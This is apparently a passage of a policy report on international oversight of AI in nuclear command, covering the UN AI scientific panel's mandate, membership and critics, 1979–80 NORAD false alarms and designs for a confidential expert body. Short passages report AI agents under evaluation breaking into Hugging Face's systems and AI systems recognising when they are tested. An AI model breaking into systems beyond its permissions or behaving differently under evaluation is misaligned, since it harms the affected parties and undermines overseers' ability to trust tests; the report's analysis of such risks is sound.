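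Independent scientists could still build simple warning systems and test them on invented data, as national teams might in exercises like those of the seismologists. But any nuclear-armed state could reply that its own system worked differently, and the scientists could not check.

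## The UN scientific panel on AI

The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts study what AI systems can do and how they go wrong. The panel works quickly, and its members include citizens of every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. But when the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, it limited the panel's work to non-military matters, so the panel cannot study AI in nuclear command.

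### The panel's terms

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. Under it, panel members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and have no mandate to run experiments. Their annual report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", meaning that it informs governments without telling them what to do. They may also publish thematic briefs when they think it necessary.

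The Secretary-General had to publish selection criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 members to the Assembly. Governments could nominate people, but the Secretary-General only had to give these nominations "due consideration". No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation. UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so. The Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures.

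The members choose their own two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups that the Assembly set up in the same resolution. The co-chairs also answer questions from the Assembly up to twice a year. The UN supports the panel from existing resources and from voluntary contributions, which must be made public.

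### How the military exclusion hardened

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in January 2025. The second revision of the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dated 4 June, used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement in which governments had promised to create the panel. A delegate could have read the phrase as background.

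Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, read this wording as a limit on the panel. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, published on 17 June 2025, the group warned that the wording might exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, even where they affect human rights.

The third revision, which the United Nations dated 24 June, stated more explicitly that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain and "does not touch" military development or use. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* listed this statement among the additions. It still described only the resolution, so a panel member might have argued that it did not restrict later studies.

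The negotiators removed that possibility on 17 July by extending the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" in the fourth revision, also published by the United Nations. The change seems to have attracted little attention. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* described a different paragraph, about later talks on AI governance, as the main substantive change.

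In their covering letter, the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one government probably objected, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) comes with a fifth revision dated 1 August. But the final resolution kept the military exclusion almost word for word.

It is not clear which government wanted the exclusion, because the drafts do not show who proposed it and Global Partners Digital did not name anyone. The exclusion suited the military powers, but that does not prove they asked for it. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China, had refused to support the second revision, but its reported complaints were about help for developing countries and the authority of governments. The exclusion may not have come from a single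 government. In March 2024 the Assembly had adopted an American-sponsored resolution on safe AI that was also confined to the non-military domain, and the negotiators cited it in their text. By 2025 this limit was close to standard wording in the UN's civilian work on AI.

### A vote on forty names

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, and in February 2026 Secretary-General Guterres announced a list of 19 women and 21 men. Lennon reports in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, cited scientific cooperation during the Cold War in response to doubts about whether such a mixed group could agree. The work of the seismologists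 who prepared the test ban supports his point, although their subject was far narrower.

The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote in August, but it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. On 12 February the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American objection that the panel was a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate wanted the UN to return to its core missions, naming international peace and security first. Moving the panel onto military subjects would still be unlikely to win American support. Nuclear command is a matter of peace and security, but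 the United States had voted against resolution 80/23 two months earlier.

The American delegation also said that it would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The complaint is strange because the panel has no authority and may not even make recommendations. The delegation's criticism of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members deserves more attention, because UN officials cut 2,600 candidates to 40 and the Assembly then voted on the list as a whole.

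Ukraine had the same difficulty. It supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, who works for the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank. Since it could not vote against him alone, it abstained on the whole list of 40. A list with members from nuclear weapons establishments would probably cause more such objections, so it would help to give governments a period to raise them before the vote.

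### Governments, companies and missing rules

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for the developing countries' bloc, says that developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. They also wanted more say in nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union's delegate says that the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first.

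The richer countries got most of what they wanted. Governments can nominate candidates and vote on the list, but they do not review the panel's drafts. Oweke was on the losing side of this argument, but he sees an advantage in the result because it gives members wide freedom to decide how they work.

The panel had that freedom partly because governments could not agree on detailed principles for it and adopted what Oweke calls a "vague resolution" instead. Member governments decide the rules of procedure for the climate and biodiversity panels, but the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs had to write theirs from scratch, including how the panel would choose evidence and review drafts. Their colleagues mostly met online and knew little about the UN. Britain's delegate had asked the members on the day of their appointment to agree on such rules and publish them.

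There was much less disagreement about keeping technology companies at a distance, but the rules did not achieve it. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page identifies them as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The limits on nationality and affiliation did not apply, because the four are citizens of different countries (Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy) and work for different companies. To restrict the industry's share of seats, the Assembly would have needed a cap on company employees as a group.

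The OPCW's working group on AI also included company employees. The conflict of interest could be more serious in a body on nuclear command, because a member's employer may be selling software to the armed forces whose systems the member is assessing.

Governments were also wary of UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donations. They wanted these agencies to provide only administrative help, and did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies.

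### The report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half. Its figures ran only to May, which in this field "already feels like a while ago", according to a UN transcript.

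The members mainly warn that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but it may arrive too late to be useful. They could still say little with confidence about several subjects, including how AI affects jobs and under what conditions private groups could use it to make biological weapons.

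The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) left out military AI and autonomous weapons, citing the resolution. It also excluded military misuse of chemistry and biology, but it does discuss biological weapons in the hands of private groups. Its scope evidently depends more on who uses a technology than on the technology itself. By the same reasoning, the panel might be able to study how criminals could use AI to fake sensor data, but not how an air force should protect its radars.

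Several of their civilian findings are nevertheless relevant to nuclear command:

- Users often take confident language as a sign that an AI system is reliable. A fluent summary of a suspected attack could therefore add to an officer's automation bias.
- Evaluators need to test the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and human operators. A good score for a model on its own would therefore be weak evidence that a warning centre was safe.
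- Leading AI systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which can make the results misleading. Software that only classifies heat signals is unlikely to do this, but an assistant that ranks options for a commander might.
- Nobody has turned human oversight into a requirement that can be measured. Governments that have promised human control of nuclear weapons therefore cannot borrow a ready-made test from civilian AI.

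The members agreed on the text by "broad consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most disputed claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. Scientists who take no instructions from governments can apparently also drift towards statements that nobody objects to, but none of them can veto a report on behalf of a state.

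Reporters repeatedly asked the co-chairs what governments should do. One asked whether an international body should examine AI models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa thought leaving recommendations out made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing.

The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. The panel's members described a UN platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option". Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats a UN-backed fund for AI as the panel's proposed answer to the concentration of AI in a few countries, and finds the fund inadequate. An assessment of AI in missile warning would face the same problem, because readers would take a finding that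 operators cannot supervise a system as advice not to install it.

### A brief on a recent incident

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published an assessment of the incident, its first thematic brief, on 21 September, less than four months after the event. By comparison, the OPCW's working group on AI had a year for its study, and the panel on nuclear war has about two years.

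The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing the goal, and its surroundings allow it to. The panel's members found that all three were present in this case. They distinguished what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty reassuring either. They also compared the safeguards with those in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

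The panel could move this fast because it already existed and could choose the subject without permission. Its secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and no UN official has to approve the findings. A group of governmental experts would have needed a new mandate from the Assembly and then agreement among its members.

The speed also had drawbacks. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", in time for the week when world leaders gather in New York. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Less scrutiny is acceptable for a first account of an incident if the members correct it later. But in a nuclear crisis, a hasty statement that one country's warning system had malfunctioned could do real harm, so a nuclear body would need a slower procedure for naming states.

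It would also hear about incidents much later, if at all, so it could not respond quickly to failures that governments kept secret. The world learned about this incident within weeks or months, but a Soviet satellite system's false report of American missiles in 1983 became widely known only in the 1990s.

### What the critics found

Many of the criticisms of the July report concern the panel's independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote that the panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts or any conditions. It had also not included declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Virginia Dignum had herself sat on the UN advisory body that recommended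 creating it.

Critics also objected that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though it warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. They thought the report smoothed over disagreements and did not explain why it gave so much more attention to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks than to everyday harms. That emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. Forty specialists finished the report in a few weeks, so haste may explain some of these faults. It does not explain the missing declarations of interest, which members had to make before they were appointed.

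Tucker and colleagues want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

The issue returned on 25 September, four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are awkward for a panel that had just passed judgement on OpenAI, though they do not show that anyone changed a finding. The story would have done less damage if the panel had published full declarations of interest in July.

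Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". He thinks this wording hides the engineers and executives who decide what a system is for. The 2019 definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had said that AI serves "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio goes too far in blaming the panel's wording largely on Bengio's views, since 40 people agreed on the report, and Bengio himself said at the launch that humans develop the technology under rules and incentives that society can change. But the objection matters for nuclear command. If experts wrote that "the AI" had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack, readers might overlook the officials who bought the system and decided how little time an operator would have to check it.

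### Whether the panel could take on nuclear questions

The Assembly could widen the mandate fairly easily. It can amend its own resolution by a vote, and 118 states supported resolution 80/23, one more than voted to appoint the panel's members. It could do so at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, when it will review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The members have said they are ready to take on new tasks from governments.

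Using the existing panel would be quicker and cheaper than creating a new body, which would need its own experts, secretariat and funding. But the panel's current members were chosen for civilian work, and their terms run until February 2029. Their official biographies mention robotics, health, children's rights and the physics of space radiation, but not nuclear weapons or military command. The General Assembly would have to add specialists or wait for the next appointments.

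The panel could also lose political support. Russia and China voted for its members, but neither supported resolution 80/23. If the panel began to study their command systems, both would have a reason to stop backing it, and governments would probably compete harder for each seat. Germany, Japan and Spain pay for much of its work and rely on American nuclear protection, so they might be uneasy about funding studies that could embarrass the United States. Members from nuclear-armed states could get into trouble at home for writing about their country's warning systems.

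Developing countries would instead complain that work on nuclear command would leave the panel less time for health, education and languages that AI serves badly, and might take most of the publicity. The panel's members work part-time and already cover seven broad fields. When they were appointed, China urged them to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, a "core issue", and Iran asked them to listen to developing countries.

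In return, governments would get fairly little. The panel only reviews existing research, and little of it concerns AI in nuclear command systems. Its members present their annual reports to the Global Dialogue, where the same exclusion applies, rather than to the First Committee.

A safer option would be to leave the exclusion in place and ask the panel for a brief on a civilian question that nuclear officials also face. For example, the panel could study how well people supervise AI when they have only minutes to decide, using evidence from air traffic control, power grids and tsunami warnings. It already plans briefs on AI in fields such as space and financial markets. A separate nuclear body could then work out which results apply to a missile warning centre. Governments could propose the brief at the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, where the panel is due to present its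 next annual report.

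## Mandate, legal basis and access to secret information

The UN AI panel's mandate excludes military uses, so research on AI in nuclear command would probably need a separate body. A majority vote is enough to create a body that reviews published papers, but it could examine a state's nuclear warning software only with that state's consent.

### Four tasks, from least to most intrusive

The least intrusive task is to summarise open research at regular intervals. For this, members need published studies, declassified records and conversations with willing experts, and they can get most of these without asking a government. The UN's panels on AI and on nuclear war both work this way.

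Governments may still want a part in the work. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how other UN bodies involve them. Representatives of 195 governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, and the whole process typically takes five to seven years. Governments have a smaller role in UNSCEAR, the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation. They supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubt that UNSCEAR's approach would suit AI as a whole, partly because AI is so closely tied to economic and security interests. For nuclear command, however, UNSCEAR's approach looks safer than the IPCC's, because no government could delete a finding.

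Developing shared terms and test methods requires more help from governments. The experts have to know what an officer in a warning centre sees and how quickly the officer must respond, but they do not need access to the software. The seismologists who prepared the test ban did similar work for seismic monitoring.

To study an incident, experts need records that only the system's owner has. These include records of what the sensors detected, what the software reported, what officers saw on their screens and what they did next. The UN's AI panel has studied one civilian incident, but most inquiries into failures in nuclear warning systems have been national.

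Verifying commitments is the most intrusive task, and it can't begin until states have made commitments precise enough to check. The IAEA does this for nuclear material, and UNSCOM did it for Iraq's weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states declare to the IAEA how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors measure it on site. To find secret sites, inspectors combine their own limited information with voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. An inspectorate for AI in nuclear command would similarly need a declaration of where each state uses trained models, access to those models, and some way to look for undeclared ones.

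A body could begin with the easier tasks and add others later. According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles. A first mandate could therefore cover open research and test methods, with a review after a few years to consider adding incidents. Listing verification at the start would probably frighten off the nuclear-armed states and gain nothing.

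### AI cannot be counted like missiles

Some specialists think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that building a bomb requires special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. AI is essentially software and leaves no such traces. Afina and Lewis conclude that checks like the IAEA's would not work, and suggest an international agency that draws on the IPCC instead.

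Missiles are also much easier to count than AI systems. Under some agreements, Washington and Moscow relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to track each other's weapons. But a satellite photograph of a missile silo does not show whether a trained model helps determine if a warning is real.

Baker is more hopeful about AI in general. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could find and check. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation would include finding ways to check a chip without exposing the data on it. This is plausible for the largest commercial models, but it does not help much with nuclear command. A model that sorts heat signals could be small enough to train on a few ordinary servers, and an inventory of chips in large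 data centres would miss it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objections to the comparison are that AI has many civilian uses, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, in part because it can show which policies are unlikely to work for AI.

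Several of these objections are weaker for AI in nuclear command, because nine governments own all the systems and companies do not run them. But the software is even harder to observe from outside than civilian AI, since these governments also hide much of the hardware. This is a strong argument against an inspectorate, though it hardly affects a body that summarises research or writes test methods, because its members would not have to count anything.

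Incident studies fall in between. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on cases in which the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing complex technologies required close cooperation and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A state that explained why its warning software had failed would take the same risk.

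### Who could block, fund or end the body

Supporters could found the body in four ways, and each gives opponents different opportunities to stop it.

| Founding text | Who can block it | Who normally pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | No single state | All UN members through the regular budget, or voluntary donors | A majority of the Assembly |
| Security Council resolution | Any permanent member | Usually all UN members, through the regular budget | Any permanent member, if the mandate needs renewal |
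| Treaty conference decision | Any party, where the parties work by consensus | The treaty's parties | The parties, under the same rule |
| Agreement among the P5 | Any of the five | The five governments | Any of the five, in practice, by walking out |

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so the resolution won 93 per cent of the vote. The Assembly needs a two-thirds majority for budget questions and for important recommendations on peace and security. The resolution would have reached two thirds even if all 44 abstaining states had voted against it, with 118 of 171 votes, or 69 per cent.

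Under a consensus rule, any one of the nine objectors could have blocked the text. In the Security Council, the United States, Russia, France or Britain could have vetoed it. An agreement among the P5 would have had no supporters, since those four opposed the text and China abstained.

Supporters of a new body cannot always count on such a large majority. In November 2026, Russia's draft on the governance of non-military AI, which the United States and the European Union opposed, won 58 per cent of the votes cast in committee, based on the count in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That was enough to pass in committee but short of two thirds.

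A majority in the General Assembly cannot make anyone share secrets. The Security Council has the legal power to require it, but any of the five permanent members could veto such a decision, and those five own most of the systems the experts would want to study.

The most workable approach is probably to combine a resolution with separate agreements. The Assembly would create the body by resolution and tell it to summarise research and develop test methods. Each nuclear-armed state willing to discuss incidents would then sign its own agreement with the body, setting out what information it would hand over, who could read it and what the experts could publish. A government could withdraw from its agreement without closing the body.

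### Paying for it during a cash shortage

The UN's regular budget comes from compulsory contributions. The United States owes the largest share, 22 per cent, and pays late. In January 2026 Secretary-General Guterres warned governments that the UN could run out of cash by July. The General Assembly had just approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for the year, roughly 7 per cent less than for 2025.

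Ten professional staff for a small expert body might cost $2–3 million a year, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of the UN budget. But even approved posts may go unfilled, because the UN leaves posts vacant when contributions arrive late. A new body would suffer more than most because it would start with no staff.

Opponents can also obstruct the body through its budget. The Assembly's budget committee normally seeks consensus, so a government that has lost the vote on the mandate can still bargain over the number of staff. Supporters could insist on a vote, but they would be reluctant to depart from consensus over a few posts.

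Donations arrive faster than regular-budget money, but they would be more awkward here than for the UN's AI panel, because a nuclear-armed state might be paying for research on its own warning system. The founders could pay for the secretariat and the yearly report from the regular budget, and for exercises and extra studies from donations, with a limit on any one donor's share. If the cash shortage delayed recruitment, UNIDIR could lend a few researchers for the first year.

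### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States had several false alarms in these years, and Congress published two of its inquiries into them within two years. These inquiries are a good guide to what an incident study can discover and how much of that a government will let the public read.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. NORAD had been testing software on its live warning computers, and simulated attack data had reached the real displays. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, shows that NORAD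 had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a test facility away from the live system for $16 million.

The next serious alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), reconstructs it almost minute by minute. A display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off after NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat.

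Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers reached this conclusion because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

AI could remove some of these clues. If a trained model combined all the sensor data and sent one result to every command post, the screens would all match even when the model was wrong. The false attack might also look realistic, since the model would have been trained on simulations of real ones. An expert body would not need any secrets to recommend keeping at least one display that receives data straight from the sensors.

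Three days later NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and sent out another false attack warning. Investigators blamed a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check the lines, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

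The senators found that NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. NORAD then installed a display for this purpose and changed the test messages so they no longer resembled attack warnings. Any country with a warning system could have used these lessons, and they revealed nothing about how well American satellites worked.

Hart and Goldwater also reported that duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings in 1979, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 were serious enough to bring in more senior officers, but none reached the final stage, which would have included the president. Before June 1980, NORAD had not kept records of false data from its own computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen thought such errors happened two or three times a year. Without such records, nobody can tell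 whether a new system is safer than the old one.

### What outsiders learned, and when

Newspapers reported the November 1979 alarm within two days, but the Pentagon wrongly said that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. A software test had entered the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how this had happened.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter on 14 November that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States did not reply until 4 December, when it called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. American officials had given their NATO allies a fuller explanation a week earlier.

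The senators finished their report in October 1980, four months after the June alarms, in a secret version and a public one. GAO, the audit office of Congress, issued *NORAD's Missile Warning System* in May 1981. The public did not learn of another alarm, on 28 May 1980, until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012.

Even official investigators with good access disagreed on some points. GAO lists the alarm of 6 June 1980 among those that led to a conference of senior officers, but Senators Hart and Goldwater do not. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, supports the senators. GAO and the senators also judged the danger differently. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the country close to nuclear war, while GAO officials testified in 1985 that American forces had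 come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible, since bombers can start their engines without the country coming close to nuclear war, but governments would quote whichever suited them.

### A constructed example: a false alarm with AI

The following case is invented. State A has nuclear weapons and uses a trained model to interpret data from its warning satellites. Engineers recalibrate a heat sensor, and two weeks later the model mistakes sunlight on high cloud for 12 missile launches. It reports them with 97 per cent confidence. Bomber crews start their engines. An officer notices that the radars, which have a separate display, show nothing, and cancels the alert after seven minutes. Five days later a newspaper reports that State A has had a false alarm.

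An independent scientific panel would be free to publish everything it knew, but it would learn about the alarm from the newspaper. Within two or three months it could publish a paper on how such models fail, including the danger of changing a sensor without retraining or retesting the model, but it would not know whether this had happened in State A. If officials blamed a careless operator, as the Pentagon in effect did in 1979, the panel would have trouble contradicting them. It might get better evidence after a national inquiry a year later, or from an archive in 30 years.

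A technical group of the P5 might hear about the incident much sooner. If State A were one of the five, its officials could call the others the same day to explain why the bombers had started their engines. At the group's next meeting, perhaps three months later, State A's engineers could describe the sensor problem so that the other four could check their own systems. State A would not have to do either, and a government's first instinct may be to defend its reputation, as in the American reply to Brezhnev. The group could publish only what all five approved, most likely a sentence or two. If State A were India or Pakistan, the group would know only what the newspaper had reported.

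A two-tier body would have a public panel of independent scientists and a smaller confidential chamber. Nuclear-armed states that had signed access agreements would each nominate a few specialists to the chamber. State A would send the chamber a short notice within 30 days and a fuller report within six months. The chamber would question State A's engineers and write two versions of its findings, as Hart and Goldwater did. The public panel would receive the open version and could publish it, with its own comments, about eight months after the alarm. Readers would learn that a recalibrated sensor had caused a trained model's mistake and that an independent radar display had exposed it, but not which satellite was involved or what its sensor could detect.

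States would tell the confidential chamber much less than they told their own parliaments or general staffs, because no security clearance covers the secrets of nine rival states. An American expert who read a full Russian incident report, for example, would learn where Russian satellites are weak. One solution is for each state's specialists to study their own country's records and answer a common list of questions. The other members would see only the answers. They would have to take some of these on trust, though they could compare the answers with what their own governments had observed from outside.

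Pouget and colleagues suggest a similar method for company secrets. Trusted intermediaries would filter, combine and anonymise sensitive data before publication. Anonymity would be harder to preserve among nine states, especially after a newspaper had named one of them. The method would work better for yearly totals, such as how many false alarms involved a trained model and how many of those an officer caught by checking another sensor.

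The chamber would also need states to preserve the right evidence. NORAD reproduced its fault after three days, but in July 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again. To reproduce a fault in a trained model, engineers would need the exact version that was running and the exact data it received, and a routine update could erase both. States could agree in advance to keep these records at home after any serious alarm, which would cost little and reveal nothing to anyone abroad.

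The two-tier body would learn and publish more than the other two if states cooperated. If they refused, its public panel would be in the same position as an ordinary independent panel but would cost somewhat more to run.

### Separating the science from the political talks

Members of the confidential chamber would answer to their governments, so they should not control what the scientists publish. In August 2024, a year before the UN created its AI panel, Pouget and colleagues made a wider case for this kind of separation, proposing two reports on AI instead of one. Governments would help write a broad UN report every few years. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, under another organisation.

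They argue that one process cannot be fast, independent and politically acceptable at once. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped write, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken it. Some critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Scientists working without governments can move faster and say more about uncertain subjects, but governments may ignore them.

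With a two-tier body on nuclear command, governments would likewise hold their political talks separately. They could reject the scientists' conclusions, but only in their own document.

A drawback of the separation is that the officials who know most about nuclear command would not be writing the scientific report. The scientists could send them drafts and publish the officials' comments, as long as the officials had no power to approve the text. Pouget and colleagues recommend links of this sort, including joint events and shared advisers, but warn against tying one report's publication to the other process. Otherwise, a government could delay the scientific report by delaying the talks.

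The case for having the scientists work outside the UN is less clear. Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for their independent report, and none fits nuclear command well. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a strong record of yearly technical reports, but only four of the nine nuclear-armed states are members: the United States, Britain, France and Israel. The network of national AI safety institutes had no Chinese member when they wrote. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, is more inclusive but often depends on funding for individual projects. Russia, China, India and Pakistan would more easily accept a UN panel with its own budget line and control over its text.

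## Membership, appointment and decision rules

A panel that controls its own text needs rules about who writes it and what happens when the writers disagree. Governments have set very different rules for six earlier groups.

| Body | Size | Who nominates | Who appoints | Capacity | Term | How members agree on a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismologists' group, 1976–1996 | Open; 27 countries in the first four sessions | Governments | Each government | Governmental | Up to each government | Consensus, with national material in appendices |
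| Groups of governmental experts | Usually 15–25 | Governments | Each government, once the Secretary-General has chosen the countries | Governmental | Until the report, usually one to three years | Consensus |
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | 25 | Member states | Director-General | Personal | Three years, renewable once | Left to the Director-General's rules of procedure |
| TPNW Scientific Advisory Group | Up to 15 | Treaty parties | President of the parties' meeting | Personal | First term ran to the 2026 review conference | No rule in the founding text |
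| Panel on nuclear war | 21 | Governments, institutions and individuals | Secretary-General | Personal | Until the 2027 report | Scientific peer review; no voting rule |
| UN AI panel | 40 | Anyone, through an open call | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Personal | Three years | No rule in the founding text; members use "broad consensus" |

Governments protected themselves with a consensus rule in bodies to which they sent their own experts. They wrote almost no rules for settling disagreements in the four groups of independent members. They may have assumed that the scientists would resolve disputes themselves, but that assumption is optimistic for a subject as contested as nuclear command.

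Under the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), only citizens of member states may sit on the board. The TPNW Meeting of States Parties' *Institutionalizing scientific and technical advice for the effective implementation of the Treaty* (2022) gives preference in the TPNW group to people who support the treaty's objectives. A similar test of opinion would be a mistake in a body on AI and nuclear risk. It would exclude many people who have run nuclear forces, and nuclear-armed states would cite it against every report.

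Pay affects membership too. TPNW group members receive no salary, and the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) provides for a panel of volunteers. The OPCW agreed to cover its board's travel and daily expenses for one meeting a year. Unpaid work is easier for people whose employers let them do it on work time, such as professors at rich universities and staff of government laboratories, than for a retired officer or a researcher in a poor country. Paying 25 members $500 a day for 30 days would cost $375,000 a year, a modest addition to the cost of a secretariat.

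### Independent scientists or government nominees

Independence makes a panel's findings more credible, while government involvement gives them political weight.

In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN's AI panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested that a committee of 15 to 20 experts write an annual report. Current employees and substantially paid consultants of governments or companies could not join, but former employees could. A council of 40 governments, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the list of experts and the final report. Any government on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority.

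The three researchers modeled this structure on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which has a council of 36 governments that appoints its technical commission, and the IAEA, which has a board of 35 governments. The researchers expected a report approved by governments to get more publicity and influence policy more. They also wanted a custom of electing the leading AI countries to the council, since a panel without them would lose credibility.

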